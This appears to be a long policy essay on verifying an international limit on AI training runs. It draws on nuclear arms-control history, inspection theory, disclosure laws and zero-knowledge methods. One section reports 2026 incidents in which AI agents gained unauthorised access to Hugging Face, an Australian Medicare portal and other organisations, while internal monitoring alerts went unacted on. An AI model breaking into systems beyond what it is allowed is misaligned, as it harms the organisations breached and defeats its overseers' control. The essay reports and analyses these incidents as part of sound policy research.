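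Israel had elections, an opposition and working courts, yet it kept the details of its nuclear arsenal from the public for about two decades after the Dimona reactor started up in the 1960s. Vanunu's story came out because he could leave the country and find a newspaper abroad, and an Israeli court punished him for speaking. An open society can thus deny whistleblowers protection on the subject an agreement would cover. The Christian Science Monitor commentary *Vanunu* argued that Israel had built the weapons under false assurances to the United States and Norway, but no inspection followed. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so international inspectors had no right to enter Dimona.

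Iran was much more closed, yet an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz before it began operating. The group named the site at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002. The case is weaker evidence that societal verification works on a closed state than it first appears, because the United States had reportedly briefed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) nearly three months earlier, according to Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis argues that American intelligence watched Iran dig two enormous holes and told the IAEA. He argues that somebody then leaked the discovery to the exiles, who mistakenly described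 the site as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Lewis relied on press reports about secret sources, so his account of the leak remains uncertain.

Publication still mattered because the press conference gave the IAEA a public report to put to Iran. Member states had been briefing the agency privately about possible undeclared work there since the early 1990s, but it could not verify any of the claims without access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) says that the agency's head asked about Natanz in September 2002 and visited in February 2003, when Iran declared the enrichment plants for the first time. Iran had by then installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings at its pilot plant, which it meant to start in June. The IAEA also learned that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it. The supplier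 state had confirmed the transfer only recently, after repeated enquiries.

Six months passed between the press conference and the visit, and the IAEA's board took more than two years to find Iran in breach of its obligations. The six-month wait was tolerable because enrichment plants take years to build. An inspection after the same wait would come too late to stop a training run that lasts a month, unless somebody reported the data centre while it was under construction.

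### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. No treaty forbade this, but the incidents show how quickly open societies find out what happens inside AI companies.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, discovered a break-in and announced it within days (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, three days after the announcement, and connected it to the break-in the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its own models as the source.

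The Australian case took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent entered a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI found this in a review it began after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The Australian government says the company knew in August, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. OpenAI emailed a public government mailbox on 10 September. The agency that received the email told Australia's cybersecurity authorities five days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Government systems had not detected it, as Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare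 breach ‘unacceptable’*.

The other two cases have less exact dates. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from the Ukrainian site bzh.life, says Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Jose and Thomas mention Google among the companies that had disclosed such incidents by 24 September.

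| Incident | Date of event | Date public | Who disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | Victim, then company | 3–5 days (OpenAI's role: 8–10 days) |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September | Government, after the company told it | 98 days |
| Gemini test | May | By 24 September | Company | Less than five months |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | 30 July | Company | Three to four months for the earliest |

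In these accounts, no whistleblower or investigative reporter brought an incident to light. The fastest disclosure came from a victim that had its own records and did not need the responsible company's permission to publish. That disclosure, in the Hugging Face case, also led OpenAI to search its records, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because of that search. In Australia, 84 of the 98 days passed before OpenAI told the government, and the other 14 passed before the government told the public.

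Journalists and prosecutors did more once the incidents were known. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account of the break-in with OpenAI's seven bullet points, and described heavy pressure on OpenAI to say more. OpenAI published 37 pages four weeks later. By then, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and texts to show delays by the Australian government.

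OpenAI's report disclosed that a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and that the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. Another internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission a month before that alert. Some employees therefore knew of the warning signs from about late May, and the public learned of them from the company itself on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the incident, but only the events of 7–13 July, so both warnings were outside the review's scope.

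A treaty violation would probably be harder to expose than any of these incidents. A forbidden training run takes place on the violator's own computers, so no outside company would detect it and publish its findings, as Hugging Face did when it noticed an intruder. The companies were admitting to accidents, but a government that deliberately broke an agreement would have strong reasons to keep quiet. The table also includes only incidents that became public, so the true delays may be longer. Even a delay of 98 days is more than three times as long as 100,000 chips would need for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

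### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours rather than 15 days.

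The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

The delays in the table were much longer than the Californian and New York deadlines, except in the Hugging Face case. But those deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident that meets the legal definition. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, which the Medicare breach did not. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company first judges whether the deception meets those conditions. Its report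 then goes to officials and is exempt from California's public-records law, so the public may see only an anonymised annual summary.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish an employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, which leaves out most technicians who might notice an undeclared cluster. It does not cover disclosure to a newspaper or a foreign inspectorate. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader and sometimes protects people who go to the press, for example when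 the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

All of these laws were written to deal with companies that endanger the public. If the national government broke the agreement, or ordered a company to build the forbidden model, an employee who followed the approved procedure might be reporting the violation to the people responsible for it. Rotblat's scheme avoids this by sending reports to an international authority, but none of these laws does so. A legislature could add such a route when it ratified an agreement, by protecting reports to the treaty's inspectors as it does reports to a domestic regulator.

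### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators would depend less on personal courage than whistleblowers do. As the first step in his plan for pacing AI development, Amodei proposes that each frontier company give an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. He compares this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic has committed to this step, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

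Reporting a violation is part of an evaluator's job, whereas an employee who does so may lose a career. Continuing access would also address the weakness of the METR and Redwood review, since evaluators already inside OpenAI in May could have seen the warnings as they arrived. But a company that chooses its evaluators, pays them and may withdraw their access has some control over what they publish. Evaluators, like inspectors at any known site, would also have little chance of discovering a secret site.

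Putting evaluators into Chinese companies would require Beijing's consent, and evaluators who are Chinese citizens would face the same pressures as the companies' staff. Foreign evaluators could leave the country and report from abroad. Evaluators' nationality and legal immunity therefore matter more in a closed state than in an open one.

### What China and its laboratories disclose

China's government knows a good deal about the country's AI companies. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must register with the authorities any public-facing generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and must undergo a security assessment. Regulators publish lists of the registered services, but outsiders do not see the full files. The rules also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a large internal model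 without registering it under them. Chinese law requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities, in some cases within an hour, which is much sooner than California's deadline. But these filings and reports go to the state, so they do not help a foreign government check whether the state itself is complying.

Chinese AI laboratories publish more than one might expect under China's political system. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing risks from frontier AI. Many Chinese developers also release their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and test what it can do.

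Technical papers can even let outsiders estimate the size of a training run. DeepSeek wrote in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text, and that 37 billion of its weights were active for each token. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so the run took roughly

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

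DeepSeek also said it used about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. Dividing the total number of operations by the chip-seconds gives 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, about a third of the chip's maximum. This rate is plausible, so the published figures are consistent with each other.

This check would not expose a lie by someone who had made all the numbers consistent. It also doesn't cover other runs, and DeepSeek's total left out its earlier research and experiments. Open weights similarly show only what a released model can do, usually after training is over, but unreleased models would matter most to an agreement to limit dangerous ones. A company can also stop publishing whenever it or the government decides to.

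Analysts can study procurement records and satellite pictures without a laboratory's cooperation. Chinese public bodies, including parts of the military, publish some of their tenders and contracts. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a Georgetown University study, used nearly 350 of them to examine what AI equipment the military was buying. Secret purchases do not appear in public notices, but analysts might use a tender for power equipment or cooling to decide where to point a satellite. An employee could explain what a particular cluster is training, but tenders and satellite pictures are unlikely to reveal it.

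### Whether openness exposes only the open side

Opponents of an agreement can reasonably object that all four incidents in the table involved American companies. Chinese laboratories may have had no such incidents or may have kept quiet about them, and an outsider cannot easily tell which. Under an agreement, the same imbalance would let Beijing learn early of American violations while Washington learned very little about Chinese ones.

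The imbalance is real, but silence from an open country also reassures its rival, while silence from a closed country barely does. Suppose that each side initially sees a 30% chance that the other is cheating. If cheating in the open state would come out 80% of the time, and nothing comes out, the chance that it is cheating falls to

(0.3 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

If cheating in the closed state would come out only 20% of the time, the same silence lowers the estimated chance that it is cheating from 30% to about 26%. The open state's clean record makes its promise more believable and gives its rival less reason to cheat out of fear. The closed state gains almost nothing from its own clean record, so if it wants the open state to stay in the agreement, it has to offer other evidence, such as inspections.

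This answers the complaint only if the open state insists on that exchange. A democracy learns nothing about its rival from its own openness, so if both sides accepted equal numbers of inspectors, it would still know less about its rival than its rival knew about it. This is a reason to ask closed states to accept more inspection than open ones, although a government that sees itself as an equal power would probably resist.

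Outside researchers correct the imbalance a little, because they mostly study the other side. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* observes that most groups that monitor nuclear sites with satellite pictures and public data are in the United States and Western Europe, and that they concentrate on countries their own governments already distrust. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* treats such data as a supplement to official verification. The workshop report warns, however, that one-sided scrutiny from powerful countries can damage trust, and that hiding something can come to look like proof of guilt. China might well dismiss findings about its data centres that came only from Washington, but it would have a harder time doing so if researchers in countries allied to neither side had independently reached the same findings.

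### Secrecy in open societies

Democracies can also hide large projects, as the United States and Britain did with the atomic bomb. Niels Bohr, a leading nuclear physicist, knew nothing of their joint project until he escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and the British government told him. Although the United States had an elected Congress and a free press throughout, wartime secrecy, patriotism and the division of work into separate compartments kept the project from the public until the government announced that it had used the bomb.

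A government that came to see frontier AI as a weapon could try to do the same by moving the most capable models into classified laboratories and prosecuting employees who described the work. SB 53 would then be of little use, because a state law cannot make a federal agency publish its secrets. Independent evaluators would need the agency's permission to enter. Vanunu's 18-year sentence shows how a democracy's courts may treat an insider who reveals classified work.

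Secrecy of this kind would be harder to arrange quickly for AI than it was for the bomb. Private companies already employ the researchers and own many of the data centres, and shareholders, suppliers and competitors would notice if a leading laboratory suddenly became secretive. That change would be the kind of warning Rotblat wanted scientists to look for. After a few years, though, a classified programme might have its own staff and buildings, and outsiders would have fewer changes to notice.

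Verification therefore depends on how open a country is about AI in particular, which its general political freedom only partly predicts. A democracy would lose much of the credibility it had gained from openness if it classified its AI laboratories, and a one-party state would gain some if it admitted foreign inspectors and let them interview staff abroad. The Soviet Union, by contrast, developed biological weapons in secret after signing a treaty that banned them. An agreement could reduce the danger on both sides by requiring each government to tell its legislature about any classified training run above the threshold, and by giving treaty inspectors the right to confirm the run's size. China's legislature is not independent of the Communist Party, so verification there would have to rely mainly on the inspectors.

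## How inspection can expose secrets

Inspectors who confirm the size of a classified training run may also learn how many chips the laboratory has, how often they fail and which government agencies use them. A government may therefore refuse inspections even when it is keeping its promises. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this problem the transparency–security trade-off and argues that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

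Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could save the money by negotiating the outcome that the race would have produced anyway. A state that wants to prove its compliance can allow inspections, so fear of secret cheating alone doesn't explain why such deals are rare. Coe and Vaynman show mathematically that if inspection had no other consequences, the two sides could always find a level of inspection that supported a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They conclude that deals are rare because inspection usually does have other consequences.

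### The least access and the most

Suppose access is measured from 0 (no inspections) to 100 (inspectors may enter any site at any time). The inspecting state needs some minimum level of access to be confident that its rival would not gain by cheating. The inspected state has a maximum it can accept, above which its rival would learn enough to gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. The two can agree only if the inspecting state's minimum is no higher than the inspected state's maximum.

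The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a 0.6 chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, as it would be in the inspection game with G = 3 and L = 2. Satellites and spies provide a 0.3 chance without any inspections, and full access would add another 0.5. The minimum then comes from

0.3 + 0.5 × (access/100) = 0.6,

which gives 60. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 3 to the inspecting state, while the secrets it would learn from full access would be worth 4 in an arms race or a war. It will keep its word as long as 4 × (access/100) is no more than 3, so the maximum is 75. Any level of access between 60 and 75 would satisfy both sides.

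Now suppose the site is on a military base, where full access would reveal secrets worth 10. The maximum falls to 30, but inspectors still need at least 60, so there is no agreement, although both states would be better off with one. If better satellites raised the chance of detection without inspections from 0.3 to 0.5, the minimum would fall to 20 and an agreement would be possible. A device that hid half the value of what inspectors would otherwise learn would raise the maximum to 60, which is just enough for an agreement.

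Coe and Vaynman's own model also includes time. In each period, a secret weapons programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side notices it with probability τ. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λ(W − V) − k.

S is what the two sides together gain from an agreement, which limits how much the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. W is what the cheater could expect once armed, and V is what it would get if caught. With S = 2, W − V = 10 and k = 0.2, a programme with a 10% chance of success per period requires a detection probability of at least 33%. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the required probability rises to 87.5%. Quick programmes therefore need much closer monitoring, which is a problem for an agreement about training runs that may last only a month.

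### Battleships, palaces and missile factories

Between the world wars, the same great powers tried to limit several kinds of weapon, which makes the period useful for comparison. The Washington and London naval treaties capped large warships but did not provide for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of a new one. Armies and air forces were harder to watch because a country could quickly call up conscripts or switch its commercial aircraft factories to military work.

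Intrusive inspections could have solved this problem, as they had in Germany after 1918, but Britain would not accept them on its own soil. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it needed to hide this from other countries. France was relying on a British guarantee against German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show that the guarantee was empty. The powers never agreed to limit their armies or air forces.

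In Iraq, inspections risked exposing how Saddam Hussein was protected. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched the country for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996, yet it continued to resist the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sensitive sites such as Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to question the office's staff because it was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam from assassins. He had reason to be afraid, since the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden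 weapons.

This history shows a risk in the rule Baker and colleagues suggest, under which refusing an inspection could count as a violation. A government that had disarmed but refused inspection because it feared a coup would look guilty. Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that without the trade-off, the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war. This is hard to establish, especially since Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

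Their example of success is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile-related sites at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the scheme good enough.

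The INF case supports the theory less clearly than the naval treaties do. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was by what officials believed about it, and Soviet beliefs changed while much else in Soviet politics was changing. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Leaders who already wanted a treaty might have decided this no matter how much inspectors could learn.

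The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important but does not show how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

### Where AI data centres fit

The technology partly determines how much inspectors need to see and what else they will see in the process. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies weapons technologies by two features. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how its makers develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. When the two uses look alike, inspectors need to see more. The second feature is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are likely to come across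 unrelated secrets, so the inspected state will accept less access.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies in this way, splitting some into periods because their features had changed. The result was 29 cases:

| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites: agreements in 2 of 2 cases | Nuclear and chemical technology, early rockets: agreements in 3 of 6 |
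| **Wide use** | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements in 16 of 16 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: agreement in 1 of 5 |

The only agreement in the bottom right cell is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of the 29 cases as strong support for their theory and none as evidence against it. But they graded the cases themselves, and they define agreements broadly enough to include export controls and terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, so the 16 out of 16 does not mean that states have brought tanks and aircraft under control.

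They expect AI to join the bottom right cell, which they call the "dead zone". Only the inner workings of a military AI system would distinguish it from a civilian one, they argue, and states would refuse to reveal them. They suggest regulating how states behave instead, since rivals can observe the effects of an action without inspecting anything. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That would be too late if creating the model is itself dangerous.

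This forecast is about military uses of AI. Data centres are not among the 29 cases, and Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors. A large data centre is easy to recognise, but its use is hard to see from outside. It is also highly integrated, and Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. He places such clusters somewhere between missiles in silos and biotechnology.

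Where AI falls depends on the rule. Monitors of a ban on military AI would have to establish the purpose of each system, so such a ban seems to belong in the dead zone. A limit on the size of training runs would apply whatever the purpose, so monitors would mostly have to account for chips and computing operations. It is therefore closer to the limits on warships, which states monitored with their own intelligence, or to those on aircraft and tanks, for which states sometimes accepted restricted inspections.

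Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from between the world wars. The powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so nobody would have needed to tell an army lorry from a commercial one. The cost to the civilian economy might have been far too high. The same objection applies, on a smaller scale, to a compute cap that also forbids useful civilian models.

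A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The two countries then limited missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the growing difference between missiles and space rockets mattered independently of the satellites.

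If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make AI easier to inspect by confining the largest training runs to buildings not used for military or intelligence work. Inspectors would then find fewer unrelated secrets. Companies would lose some freedom to move chips between jobs, and the separation would not make military training runs easier to inspect.

### Whether openness makes inspection cheaper

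Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous for an open state, because inspectors discover little new when a free press already reports on the economy, the army and politics, and civilian firms own the relevant sites. If the government hides these things and the military runs the sites, inspectors might expose corruption, economic weakness or dissent among officers.

In the invented example, outsiders have a 0.5 chance of detecting cheating in the open state without inspections, because they can read its newspapers, and full access is worth 4 to its rival. The minimum level of inspection is then 20 and the maximum is 75. For the closed state, the chance of detection is 0.3 and full access is worth 10, so the minimum, 60, exceeds the maximum, 30. It makes sense to ask closed states for more inspection, because a lack of reported cheating there reassures nobody, but inspection is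 also most dangerous for those states.

A ruling party faces danger from its own people as well as from foreign armies. If a Chinese data centre trained frontier models and also ran police surveillance, an inspector with a legitimate question about its chips might learn how the party watches its opponents. Beijing could then have the same reason that Saddam had to keep inspectors out of the Special Security Office, even if it had declared every training run.

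Democracies have refused inspections too. Britain did so in the 1930s to hide its empty military stores, and the United States feared at the time that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines. In the 1980s, American officials balked at their own inspection proposal for the INF Treaty. Both countries had free newspapers, but the newspapers had not published these particular secrets. Openness reduces the risk of inspection only for facts that are already public.

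The most valuable secrets of American AI companies include the weights of unreleased models, training methods and their work for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Daley adds that monitors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. China has more to gain from learning such secrets while American companies are ahead, so in this respect inspection may harm the open state more than the closed one.

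If these secrets raised the value of full access to the open state from 4 to 10, its maximum would drop from 75 to 30, the same as the closed state's. An agreement would still be possible, because inspectors would need only 20. For AI, openness may help mainly by reducing how much inspection is needed, and only a little by making inspection safer. Even this advantage would disappear if the government classified its AI laboratories and outsiders' chance of detecting cheating fell back to 0.3.

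Concern about commercial secrets alone has not prevented agreements. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would let the Soviet Union spy on their nuclear industry. They also recognised that the inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would reduce its reasons to attack. Chemical companies later pressed for limits on inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets, but the convention still has intrusive verification. However, Vaynman and Volpe point out that nuclear plants are separate from most other military activity, so inspectors learn little there about the rest of a country's forces. A computing cluster shared with an intelligence agency lacks this separation, so inspecting it could reveal the agency's work.

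### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better monitoring technology should reduce the minimum access that inspectors need. Daley argues that it can also reduce the maximum access that the inspected state will allow, because software that finds a forbidden training run in a set of records can also find other information there. A series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine this with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems could infer from data that its rival stores today.

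In the first worked case, any access between 60 and 75 was acceptable. If better software increases what full access adds to the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.6, the minimum falls to 50. But if the same software also doubles the value of the secrets from 4 to 8, the maximum falls to 37.5, below the minimum, and the agreement becomes impossible.

Daley describes a loop in which the inspected state, fearing these inferences, supplies less data and leaves its rival with more doubt. Politicians who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, much as opponents of a nuclear test ban did by arguing that underground explosions could be muffled. In the example, raising the required chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.8 would increase the minimum from 50 to 83. Inspectors would then have to ask for more access, which would make the inspected state even more afraid of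 spying.

Daley shows that this could happen, but he has no measurements of the size of the effect. If the better software raised the value of the secrets only from 4 to 5, the two states could still agree on anything between 50 and 60. If the software could find only violations, the range would widen to between 50 and 75. The effect of better monitoring therefore depends on whether engineers can separate evidence of compliance from everything else in the data.

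Daley calls this requirement filterability. He wants designers to specify what each monitoring method can reveal beyond compliance, and to test how much leaks when monitors ask repeated questions or combine several sources. The inspected state should be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise to ignore information unrelated to compliance. He says it is conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile government.

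### Methods that disclose only the result

The INF sensor is a simple precedent because it revealed only one fact about each missile. An equivalent system for AI would report whether a laboratory had stayed below a compute threshold without revealing its code, its data or the size of its runs.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if monitors can choose a new threshold for each question. They could ask whether a run was above half the legal limit, then above a quarter or three quarters, and so on, halving the remaining range each time. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten answers would reveal the size of the run to within about 10²³ FLOP. An agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and restrict how often monitors could ask them.

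A more general cryptographic tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. A laboratory might use one to prove that the operations in its sealed records add up to less than the threshold. It is not yet known whether such proofs are practical for large AI systems. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers, among other cases, an AI system that assesses whether an employee is fit for work. The employer should be able to check the conclusion without seeing medical records. Ideally, the check would also take far less work than the original computation. The paper cites research showing that such quick checks have limits for computations that consult an outside source of answers, even when privacy does not matter. It is unclear how far those limits would affect a plain count of operations.

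A zero-knowledge proof would also be only as good as the records behind it, and it could not reveal a hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues propose sending readings from network taps and power sensors to small computing clusters that both sides have physically secured, where they would be analysed confidentially. Each side has reason to distrust equipment supplied by the other, since inspectors could use theirs to spy and the host could use its own to falsify readings. Nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of this equipment, and the recording device proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is still a schematic design.

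Baker and colleagues apply the same principle to whistleblowers. Under their scheme, employees would privately report a narrow set of violations. This protects unrelated secrets but gives up the pressure that a newspaper story can put on a reluctant inspectorate.

There is little evidence that these methods keep secrets. Daley cites one study in which researchers measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he cautions that it does not show whether a whole monitoring system could resist a hostile state. The experiments that identify AI training from power readings test only whether monitors can detect a violation. A sensor could pass that test and still reveal far more than a laboratory would accept.

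States could instead give the access to a neutral organisation that reported only whether each side was complying. Daley imagines a jointly controlled technical secretariat that would receive narrowly defined records and request a closer look when something seemed wrong. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off, but both states would have to trust it to report violations and keep out spies. The UN inspectorate in Iraq failed to keep the CIA out of its teams.

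Governments can find out which of these methods work before they agree on a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later incorporated many of the group's ideas. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for testing to take that long. He proposes short rounds of tests, perhaps unofficial at first, in which chip makers, AI companies, government agencies and independent scientists would measure what each method detects, what confidential information it exposes and how quickly it gives warning.

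## Whether checks and balances make promises more reliable

Testing can improve monitoring, but a government that expects to be caught may still break an agreement if the consequences would be minor. Openness is supposed to make them more serious, because voters, legislatures and courts can punish a leader who breaks a promise.

In the inspection game with G = 9 and L = 1, where L is the loss when caught, deterrence required a 0.9 chance of detection. If the leader also expected to lose 8 at home, L would rise to 9 and the required chance would fall to 0.5. Political scientists have argued for three decades over whether leaders face such domestic costs and whether democratic leaders face more of them. Most of their evidence concerns threats of war and military alliances, so it bears on arms control only indirectly.

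### The theory of audience costs

Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis between two states as a war of attrition. At each moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. Domestic audiences punish a leader who backs down, and the punishment grows as the public confrontation continues.

Suppose a leader would lose 4 by going to war and 2 by conceding quietly, and so would rather concede. If a public threat adds an audience cost of 3, the leader would lose 5 by conceding and would rather fight. Making the threat in public therefore makes it believable. A leader who never intended to fight would also hesitate to risk the audience cost, so the threat itself gives the rival some evidence of the leader's intentions. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is always less likely to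 back down.

In Fearon's model, leaders threaten to act, whereas arms control requires a government to refrain from something. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if the public dislikes inconsistency, it should also punish a leader who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. By the same logic, it should punish a president who agreed to a compute threshold and secretly exceeded it.

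Kenneth Schultz (1998) argues in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* that a foreign government can judge a threat by how the opposition party responds to it. The opposition wants to win office, so it will not support a threat it expects to end in humiliation or oppose one it expects to succeed. If both parties support a threat, it is probably genuine, and if the opposition attacks it, the government may be bluffing. A rival could judge an arms agreement in the same way, since an agreement that the opposition publicly supports will probably survive the next election.

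A one-party state cannot send this signal. Weeks (2008) points out in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that Schultz's mechanism needs legal and public competition between parties, and an opposition that knows enough about the policy to judge it. Even in a democracy, a legislature that never learns about classified training runs would not meet the second condition.

### Whether voters punish broken promises

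*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. Tomz gave more than a thousand American adults a short account of a country invading its neighbour. In one version, the president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, the president threatened to drive the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both. Each person read a randomly assigned version, so the empty threat should explain any difference in their answers. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among those who had read about the threat. This gap was larger when the president had escalated further, and it was especially clear among politically active people.

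A president deciding whether to back down would also want to know how voters would react to a war. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager objects that Tomz did not measure this, and so could not show whether the penalty for backing down was large enough to change a decision. The same gap matters for AI, because a president tempted to break an agreement would weigh voters' anger against how they might react if a rival took the lead.

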